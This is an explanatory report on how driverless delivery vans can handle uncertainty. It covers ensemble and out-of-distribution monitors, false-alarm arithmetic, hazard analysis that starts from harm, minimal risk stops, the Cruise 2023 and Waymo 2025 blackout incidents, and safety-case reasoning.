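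If the van meets an unfamiliar object, such as a shop-window dummy on a trolley, and all four models give it a 0.99 probability of being a person, there is no disagreement and hardly any total uncertainty, so the alarm does not go off. Disagreement and total uncertainty are just as low in the dangerous case, where all four models give 0.01 to a person in a striped coat. The models can easily make the same mistake because they learned from the same images.

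### Criticism of the disagreement measure

Even when the models differ, the measure can understate their epistemic uncertainty. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of total uncertainty and disagreement. Suppose three of the four models give a pedestrian a probability of 1 and the fourth gives 0.9. The total uncertainty is 0.17 bits, of which 0.05 is disagreement. They prove that, for a question with two possible answers, no other four predictions with the same total could show more disagreement. When confident predictions differ slightly, most of the uncertainty will therefore look aleatory, whatever its source.

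Larger networks tend to be more confident, which makes this problem worse. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, holding back three of the ten classes to use as unfamiliar images. In the largest networks, disagreement among the models made up only about 20 percent of the total uncertainty, and the remainder, which is supposed to be aleatory, was often better at picking out the unfamiliar images. Detection improved with larger networks and with more models, so the ensembles were still useful even though the labels "epistemic" and "aleatory" were misleading.

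In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) questions the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, a hidden coin decides the answer at one place, and all the training data come from another place where the coin has no effect. The uncertainty about the first place is one bit, all of it epistemic, since anyone who knew how the coin landed would know the answer. No amount of data from the second place reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation at the first place removes it. For the van, heavy rain is like the first place and dry driving is like the second.

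Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can reflect the training procedure more than the state of knowledge. In one kind of training, all the models converge on the same answer, so disagreement falls to zero even though the full bit of uncertainty remains. In another, disagreement is left over from the random starting values, and its size depends on a setting the engineers choose. The van company should therefore reset its alarm threshold every time it retrains the models.

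*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several faults in the entropy measure, including that it is not highest when ignorance is complete, and uses the variance of the models' probabilities instead. Variance does not help with the shop-window dummy either, because four identical probabilities have zero variance.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the entropy measure has drawbacks but defends it by pointing to its practical success in detecting unfamiliar and misclassified inputs. Both sides can be right, because strong disagreement is a good reason for the van to slow down, but agreement is only weak evidence that conditions are familiar.

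### Whether a model can learn what is unfamiliar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns whatever features separate its classes, and its training doesn't require those features to separate the classes from everything else. Feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and low confidence indicates uncertainty about which label to choose. An unfamiliar object can therefore have ordinary features and get a confident label.

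Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also tested 14 larger models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to pass 95 percent of familiar images, confidence-based methods missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. Every confidence-based method they tried did about as well as chance on pictures of stripes, one of the unfamiliar categories.

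The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Engineers can train the model to give uncertain predictions for a collection of outliers, but when Li and colleagues did this, accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions fell by more than 10 percent. A van's detector trained this way might assign lower confidence to ordinary pedestrians in fog. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the outliers in training resembled those in the test. Collecting more familiar data made one method based on epistemic uncertainty worse at spotting unfamiliar images, because the extra data reduced uncertainty about the model's parameters. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, but improved slowly on unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones.

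Detection also has mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Some failures come from overlap, where the same image could be familiar or unfamiliar. For example, a sufficiently realistic dummy looks exactly like a person, so no algorithm can separate the two by sight. But detection can fail even without overlap, because the training data don't show where the familiar region ends. An image that falls between two training examples might be a new kind of thing or an example of a familiar kind that nobody happened to photograph.

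In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of an earlier paper, Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also show that detecting unfamiliar images is learnable when those images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a less pessimistic theoretical result by relaxing the requirement that one fixed number of examples be enough for every possible case. Detection then becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but not if the two groups merely don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks often have such helpful properties.

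This reply is reasonable for thick fog or a failed camera, which change the whole image. It is less reassuring for the striped coat, because most of the image is familiar and the dangerous difference covers a few hundred pixels. The theory also gives no fixed number of examples, so the company cannot use it to determine when it has collected enough.

### The arithmetic of rare alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of familiar ones, which would be much better than the average result in Li and colleagues' tests. Suppose also that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames there are then

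- 100 unfamiliar frames, of which the monitor catches 95, and
- 999,900 familiar frames, of which it wrongly flags 9,999.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. If the van checks ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 familiar frames.

With the weaker performance that Li and colleagues measured, a monitor would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and wrongly flag about 50,000 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,250 would be correct.

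The company can improve these odds by requiring several flagged frames in a row. False alarms are not independent, since whatever triggers one will often trigger another in the next frame, so three in a row will happen more often than the once in a million sets of three that independence would imply. The company therefore has to measure the hourly rate of false alarms on real drives rather than calculate it from the rate per frame.

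A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If each alarm slows the van by 5 km/h for a few seconds, a hundred false alarms may be acceptable for one correct one. But if the van stops in traffic at every alarm, the monitor creates a new hazard, and the company will soon switch it off.

### Scoring a monitor by the hazards it averts

Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so the share of unfamiliar inputs a monitor flags is a poor measure of safety. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three other measures. Safety gain is the amount of hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the amount that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to needless alarms.

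Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway system. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others, where it made an error on 20.2 percent of the images. Their published figures give these results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
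| Domain (position and attitude) | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution (four image properties) | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope (internal features) | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors were hardly better. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would. Together the three caught nearly half the errors, but mostly by rejecting a lot of images. Images that the model had handled correctly but the monitors rejected made up 31 percent of the whole set. Dario and colleagues say this loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

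The out-of-distribution monitor did better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. In the thickest artificial fog, it caught 96 percent of the model's errors but also needlessly rejected two-thirds of all the images. Dario and colleagues defend this as a reasonable precaution, since such conditions are rare. The good results did not carry over to every kind of damage. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only about 15 percent of the errors, apparently because the blur left the four image properties within their normal ranges.

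Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor's alarms could prevent crashes. The monitor checks a driving system that turns camera images into a planned path. It uses the system's internal data and the predicted paths of other road users to estimate whether the plan will bring the car too close to one of them. The researchers did not train it to recognise unfamiliar scenes.

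They ran it in a simulator on 20 dangerous situations, 50 times each, and had the car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. Collisions fell from 63.9 percent of runs to 23.7 percent. A simple rule, braking whenever the system's own predictions overlapped its plan, reduced them to 33.3 percent, so the learned monitor's further improvement was useful but smaller. The monitor did worst with oncoming vehicles, where 55.6 percent of runs still ended in a collision.

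The researchers also tried a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. It repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the planned path varies. In the simulator, it predicted dangerous plans with an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. An ensemble of five complete planners did much better on recorded real driving, but only after the researchers added the hand-written overlap rule.

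The simulator contained only dangerous situations, so it could not be used to measure how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily. On about 50 minutes of recorded driving, a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two minutes caught 34 to 54 percent of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving system. At that rate, each delivery van would have 300 false alarms a day. Xiong and colleagues point out that 50 minutes is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour, and they do not claim that the monitor is ready for real roads.

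A test can overstate a monitor's ability even when it uses real failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that predict when a planned direction will differ from an expert driver's. Such differences are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone (such as "turn left") predicted them with an AUC of 0.795. Within sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance. The van company should check that its monitor can tell good detections from bad ones on the same street in the same light, rather than only telling night from day.

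### What a hazard analysis may credit

The company can credit a domain monitor only with enforcing the limits it measures, and should allow for the sensor's failures and delays. If the rain sensor misses one heavy shower in 200, the analysis should still assume that the van drives through one in 200.

A safety analysis can credit an out-of-distribution or ensemble monitor against a listed hazard only for the share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches early enough for the van to respond. Suppose the detector misses one mobility-scooter user in 100, and the monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images in general. Only one scooter user in 2,000 would go unnoticed if the monitor also caught 95 percent of the detector's misses. But the detector may miss the scooter users whose features look like a parked vehicle's, and a monitor that uses the same features might catch none of them,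 leaving the rate at one in 100.

The engineers should therefore collect cases that the detector missed and count how many triggered a timely alarm from the monitor. If the monitor gave a timely alarm in all of 60 independent misses of scooter users, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in no more than 4.9 percent of such cases. That would justify reducing the estimated rate about twentyfold. If the detector misses scooter users in one of every 100 encounters, collecting 60 misses would take about 6,000 encounters, so the company would probably have to stage most of them.

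For hazards that nobody has listed, the best available evidence is the test log. Five of its hazardous encounters were the only ones of their type, so each was new when the drivers met it. The engineers can replay these five to a monitor that was trained, and had its threshold set, without them. If the monitor raises a timely alarm in all five, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is still 45 percent, so the analysis could assume at most that the monitor roughly halves the risk from new hazards. The fleet should add about one such encounter a day. If the monitor catches every one for two months, the company could claim a much larger reduction, at least for the kinds of hazard that get into the log.

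Any credit for the detector applies only to the threshold and software version that the engineers tested. Operators who are tired of false alarms will want to raise the threshold, which can remove most of the protection even though the hazard analysis stays the same. The safety case should therefore state the threshold and the false-alarm rate per hour, and the company should withdraw the credit if anyone changes the threshold without repeating the tests.

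## Designing a safe response to conditions nobody listed

When a monitor catches only half of the detector's errors, nobody can say in advance which ones it will miss. The van company therefore has to plan for moments when the detector is wrong and no alarm goes off. It can do this without knowing the cause of the error, because many of the measures that would still protect a pedestrian work the same way whatever the cause.

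### Starting from the harm

The analysts begin with an injury they want to prevent, such as the van hitting a person. They assume that the detector has failed to report the person, for an unknown reason and length of time, and look for anything that would still prevent the injury. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) uses a similar method for a driverless vehicle on the hard shoulder of a motorway. Some entries in its hazard table link a malfunction, such as "no stop", to a possible collision without saying what caused the malfunction.

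Suppose the van is driving at 40 km/h towards a person who is standing in its lane, 40 metres ahead. It needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², so its stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a = 5.6 + 10.3 ≈ 16 metres.

The van covers the other 24 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If the detector recovers within that time, the van can still stop. If the error lasts longer, something other than the detector has to stop the van.

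The company could add a short-range radar with its own connection to the brakes and one written rule, which is to brake for anything solid within 12 metres in the van's path. The radar does not have to recognise a person, so stripes on a coat do not affect it. At 40 km/h, the van cannot stop within 12 metres and would still hit the person at about 24 km/h. At 30 km/h it needs only 10 metres to stop, so the radar prevents this collision only if the company also lowers the van's speed.

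The analysts should then assume that the person steps out from between parked cars, five metres ahead. Even with a perfect radar, a van travelling at 30 km/h would hit them at about 28 km/h. A van travelling at 20 km/h would hit them at about 7 km/h. The company can lower the speed limit beside parked cars or keep the vans off such streets. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California restricted where Waymo could drive in November 2026 by ordering it to stop driving on freeways.

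The analysts repeat the exercise with the radar broken as well, and again with a false detection that makes the van brake in front of a cyclist. The radar cannot prevent the false braking because it can add braking but not cancel it.

| | Analysis from listed causes | Analysis from the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | The detector misses a mobility-scooter user at dusk | The van is about to hit a person whom the detector has not reported |
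| Typical remedy | More examples and tests of scooter users | Lower speed, a separate radar, limits on streets |
| Protection against unlisted causes | Little | Good, if the remedy does not depend on the detector |
| Estimate of frequency | Possible for each cause | None without other evidence |
| Main cost | Data and engineering time | Slower or smaller service |

The company needs both analyses. Without listed causes, its engineers would not know what to correct in the detector, and they could justify almost any restriction, even keeping the van in the depot permanently. The analysis that starts from harm can also miss things, because the analysts still have to list the harms. A team that thinks only of collisions will not consider a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a parked van.

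### Four strategies from safety engineering

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies four general strategies to learned components. The strategies come from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who compared safety measures across many fields of engineering.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when engineers build an airship without hydrogen. For machine learning, Varshney recommends models that people can read and inputs that are causally connected to the answer. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a team at IBM that used readable rules to predict which employees would resign. The team noticed that some rules relied on contracts that required staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period, so the pattern would end when the contracts did.

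Readable models are less accurate, which rules them out for the van's detector. Explaining a complex network afterwards is not inherently safe design, because the network does not use the explanation to make its decisions. The van company can instead apply inherently safe design to the vehicle by lowering its speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter but slows deliveries. It does not remove dangers that exist even at low speed, such as a wheel crushing somebody.

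Safety reserves are the extra strength that engineers build into a bridge in case the load is heavier than expected. Varshney's version for learned components uses θ for whatever the engineers do not know about the conditions of use. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk that any model could achieve if the engineers knew θ. They choose the model with the smallest value of

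max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ),

or they use the difference between the two risks instead of the ratio.

For example, detector A misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 8 percent in heavy rain. Detector B misses 0.3 percent and 3 percent, and the best possible rates are 0.1 and 2 percent. The worst ratio of a detector's miss rate to the best possible rate is 4 for A and 3 for B, so the engineers choose B. If only 1 percent of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, B misses almost twice as many people overall (0.33 percent compared with 0.18). The engineers accept these extra misses in return for a reserve against difficult conditions. That reserve covers only the conditions they included in θ, so a calculation about rain gives no protection against striped coats. No comparable unit exists for how strange an image is, whereas bridge builders can measure their reserve in tonnes.

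Safe failure means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, as a fuse does. A learned component can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. This takes staff time, causes delays, and works only if the component recognises the difficult cases. Low confidence does not reliably identify them, so Varshney recommends that people examine every case with a rare combination of features. Human review suits a loan application, but a van approaching a pedestrian cannot wait for it. According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, when a system must respond within milliseconds, only measures that stop it in a reasonable way are fast enough.

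Procedural safeguards include audits, training, warnings and public access to data. They are often cheap to introduce, but the company must pay for them every year and people must keep following them. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating rare events for surgical robots, such as a control failure or a wrong command from a novice, to find out when the team should switch to conventional surgery. Procedures cannot prevent an injury that happens faster than people can act, and a drill prepares staff best for events similar to the one they practised.

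### The minimal risk condition

For a driverless vehicle, safe failure usually means reaching a minimal risk condition, the state it enters when it cannot safely continue. Normally it pulls over or stops where it is and switches on its hazard lights. The name is misleading because, as Kröger and Brettin (2026) explain in *Automated vehicles*, this is the least risky state available at that moment, which may still be too risky to accept.

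They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including hardware faults, lost radio contact and sudden fog. One group covers what the designers did not consider, such as values beyond the limits they had assumed and combinations of events nobody imagined. Stopping is therefore the standard response to almost everything the hazard list leaves out, although the designers cannot have checked that it is right in each case.

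A stopped van can block a tram, hide a child from other drivers, or cause a crash behind it. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that less movement means less risk. They collected public reports of stops that caused trouble. In one case from 2024, several driverless cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Because they did not count the stops that went well, their collection shows how stopping can cause harm but not how often it does.

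The timing of the response also matters. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Until the car is a certain distance from the crossing, it can still stop in time. After that, braking can only reduce the harm. For the van at 30 km/h, this distance is about 10 metres, and longer on a wet road.

Restarting after a stop can also be difficult. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after an operator or the vehicle's own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This is hard to confirm if the cause is unknown. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how to rejoin traffic or on what to do with a partly working vehicle. They also warn that a remote operator may suddenly have to understand a complicated scene after a long quiet period,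 which makes mistakes more likely.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard definition to include a minimum level of safety. A car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, would then fail to meet the definition. The terminology, however, is moving towards a weaker claim. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records a change in one table of the new UN regulation, from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. "Mitigated" is more accurate, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

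### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. A car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

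The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Braking at once would have avoided the collision, but the car did not send a braking command for another half second. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. The woman survived with severe injuries.

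Cruise had programmed its cars to respond according to the type of collision. In many cases a car would leave the traffic lane, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook this collision for a side impact and directed the car to pull over. According to Carrier Management (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had also failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged its own position.

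An analyst could have found the weakness without imagining this sequence of events, by asking what would keep the car from injuring somebody underneath it if the software misjudged a collision for an unknown reason. Cruise's design had no reliable safeguard for that. The car stopped when it did because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which put the software into a restricted mode. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A rule that the car must stay still after any collision until a person has checked would have covered this case and many others.

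Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have kept track of a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman objects to letting developers' opinions of what is reasonable override methodical safety work. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 15 mph, the van fleet would take between 11 months and 9 years to drive that far.

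The procedural safeguards failed as well. Cruise had a plan for responding to crashes, but staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, although the remote staff knew somebody was hurt.

Cruise recalled 950 units of its software and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this collision. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision it detects, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that public anger over cars blocking streets could explain why Cruise's designers had wanted them to clear the road quickly. Two months before the collision, about ten Cruise cars had stopped together in the North Beach district and blocked the streets.

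### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city caused harm by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. This timeline comes mainly from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's message from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

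| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals, without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above the usual number |
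| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. During the blackout, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars were left waiting at junctions.

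Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Some later accounts misreported these stops as 1,500 stranded cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars.

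The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Most of the stops did little harm, but a few delayed people responding to emergencies.

Waymo later pointed to the backlog of requests, which Smith had also suggested as a possible cause, rather than the loss of mobile connection that outside experts had first suspected. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo called the situation a novel challenge, but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time." Both descriptions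 are partly right, because Waymo had prepared for a dark signal but apparently not for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals on the same afternoon.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both are sensible remedies for the next power cut, but they address a cause that is now known. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported.

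### When the whole fleet needs help at once

The blackout is a common cause, a single event that affects many vehicles or safeguards at once. Such an event can defeat a fallback that works well for each vehicle separately.

Suppose the van company has four remote operators and each request takes one of them a minute, so they can answer 240 requests an hour. On a normal day each van asks for help once every two hours, which makes 100 requests an hour for the fleet. If the requests are independent, more than four will be in progress at once only about 3 percent of the time, so four operators seem to be enough.

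Now a power cut affects the streets where half the vans are driving, and each of those 100 vans asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving. This would produce about 350 requests an hour. The queue grows until enough vans are standing still to slow the flow of new requests. If w is the time in hours between a request and its answer, the queue settles when

100/(1/3 + w) + 100/(2 + w) = 240.

This gives a w of about 0.18 hours, or 11 minutes, with about 44 of the 200 vans standing still at any moment. The calculation leaves out vans blocking each other, which Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco, so the real delays could be longer.

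Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough is difficult to judge from outside, because it depends on how often the cars request help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies the office questioned would disclose this.

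Remote staff are only one of the resources that vans share:

| Fallback | For one van | For the whole fleet at once |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Answers within a minute or so | The queue grows |
| Mobile network | A second network may cover a dead spot | A blackout can disable every network |
| Space to pull over | The van finds a gap at the kerb | Vans fill the gaps and then block lanes |
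| Recovery crew | Arrives within half an hour | There are too few crews, and traffic delays them |
| Depot | Has space and power | May have lost power too |

Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often enter a minimal risk condition when they cannot reach remote staff in time. Stopping is reasonable for one car in a dead spot, but a network failure could make a whole fleet stop within minutes. Collisions in an earthquake would also stop many vehicles at once. If every van that had hit something waited for an operator, as Koopman's advice requires, the company would need far more operators than on a normal day.

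The analysts can apply the method from the start of this section to the fallback by assuming that no van can get remote help, for an unknown reason and length of time. Each van then needs a way to reach a harmless stopping place by itself, unless it has hit something. The company should stop sending out vans as soon as waiting times for remote help rise, since recalling a fleet takes time. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests for remote help surged, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension. The company should also help vans that block emergency vehicles first, and keep a separate phone line for the emergency services. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to answer such a line within 30 seconds.

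The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test in exercises with local agencies and update as their fleets grow. A useful exercise for the van company would be to switch off remote assistance for all 200 vans, first in simulation and then on a quiet morning with staff on the streets, and count how many end up in a bad location.

### What caution costs

Excessive caution can remove the benefit of driverless vehicles. According to KQED, Waymo says its cars have 88 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. If a city takes such cars off the road for a minor weakness, many of their passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and more people may be hurt. The van company cannot make this argument yet because its test log is too short.

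Caution can also move risk to other people. Each of Waymo's confirmation checks made one crossing a little safer for the people near that car, but together the checks delayed an ambulance. A comparison of crash rates would not include the patient's delay. After a city hearing on the blackout, the county transportation authority recorded that officials and Waymo agreed companies rely too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars (SFCTA, 2026).

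These objections are strong against caution that applies everywhere, such as stopping a van for every alarm, but weaker against measures that cause little disruption and apply where people are close. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h for 100 metres takes three extra seconds. A van that did this 200 times a day would lose ten minutes of its ten-hour shift.

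## Deciding on release and learning from surprises

The van company now has test results, an estimate of how many hazards its test drivers never encountered, and fallbacks for when the detector is wrong. The decision to allow the vans on public streets without a driver usually depends on a safety case, which must state what the company does not know as well as what it does.

### What the safety case claims

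Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write the main claim about a learned component as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here A is the set of assumptions about the conditions of use, M is the model, and G is the guarantee its output must satisfy. For the van, A could be the limits of its operational design domain, and G could be that the detector reports every person within 30 metres and locates them to within 20 centimetres.

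No detector satisfies such a guarantee for every image, so Burton and Herd relax it. If p(i) is the probability that the component meets input i in use, it is acceptably safe when

(Σ p(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G) / (Σ p(i) over inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion, such as 99.99 percent.

Engineers do not know p, so they estimate the failure rate from a test set that gives every image equal weight. Often they cannot check G directly either, so they measure properties they expect to be related to it, such as resistance to blur. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the true rate on the road the "assurance gap". Statistics can close part of this gap, but the rest depends on whether the assumptions behind the estimate are right.

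### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd keep track of those assumptions with a method from 2011, in which the team writes a confidence argument alongside the safety argument. For each important step, the team says why it believes the step, lists any remaining doubts about the context, evidence or inference, and explains why those doubts are too small to matter.

A doubt about context concerns the conditions assumed in the safety argument. The van's safety case might be based on an estimate that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a mobility scooter, and that estimate would be too low near a retirement home. The company can reduce this doubt by counting scooter users on the actual delivery routes and counting again whenever the routes change.

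The evidence may be weaker than it looks. Suppose the detector found all 300 scooter users in a staged test, but they were volunteers who sat upright, rode one of two scooter models and knew where the van would come from. A second test set would help if a different team drew it from ordinary street recordings and checked the labels by hand.

Even with sound context and evidence, the conclusion may not follow. In the safety case, the engineers infer that because the detector finds scooter users, the van will brake for them. But the planning software might treat them as moving at walking pace, as with electric scooters, and brake too late. To test this inference, the engineers can run the whole van against moving dummies on scooters and count how often the detector finds the dummy but the van still comes too close.

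Burton and Herd grade uncertainty on a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is chance variation, and the next is statistical confidence in a measurement. The higher levels cover doubts about whether the evidence is complete and relevant and, at the top, whether anyone understands what produces the outcomes. Numbers describe the two lower levels well but are less useful for the higher ones, where engineers have to rely on judgement.

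In this scheme, a high-confidence argument has only mild uncertainty at all four levels, meaning the engineers know enough to make a precise judgement at each. The argument for the van's detector would probably fall short at the top level, because nobody knows which patterns of clothing the detector confuses with barriers. Another 10,000 test images would narrow the confidence interval but do little to identify those patterns. The company therefore needs to base more of its safety case on things its engineers understand better, such as the van's low speed and its separate braking radar.

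Researchers have also proposed ways to combine all the doubts about a safety argument into a single confidence score. Burton and Herd point out that these methods need a reliable confidence value for each part of the argument, and that these values involve subjective judgement.

### Recording possible defeaters

A defeater is a reason why the argument may be wrong. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed in 2013 that engineers build confidence by listing defeaters and eliminating them one at a time. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a recording of the van failing to brake. Others cast doubt on the evidence or show how the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound.

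The van's record might include these entries:

| Possible defeater | What would settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The test drivers avoided streets that they found difficult | Compare the logged routes with the delivery routes | Eliminated |
| The latest software update changed how the detector responds to wheelchairs | Repeat the wheelchair tests on the new version | Open, blocks release |
| The braking radar does not detect people behind a wire fence | 50 staged runs on the test track | Open, vans avoid those streets |
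| The detector confuses some other pattern of clothing with a barrier | No known test covers every pattern | Accepted, with lower speed near the kerb |

The last entry is important because engineers may be tempted to leave out defeaters they cannot eliminate, and those are the ones the person who signs the release most needs to know about.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as nine out of ten. This ratio is a reasonable way to track progress but a poor measure of safety, because the tenth defeater may matter more than the other nine. Like a hazard list, the list of defeaters contains only what somebody thought of. A company could also improve its score by adding trivial defeaters that are easy to eliminate.

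### Whether safety cases improve decisions

There is little good evidence that safety cases lead to better decisions. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, reviewed their use in 2011 and found that hardly anyone had evaluated them carefully. The comparisons that exist are hard to interpret. For example, Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved enforcement to a different regulator, so any later change in accident rates could be due to either or both.

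Leveson's main worry was confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, so she recommended looking for ways it could be unsafe instead.

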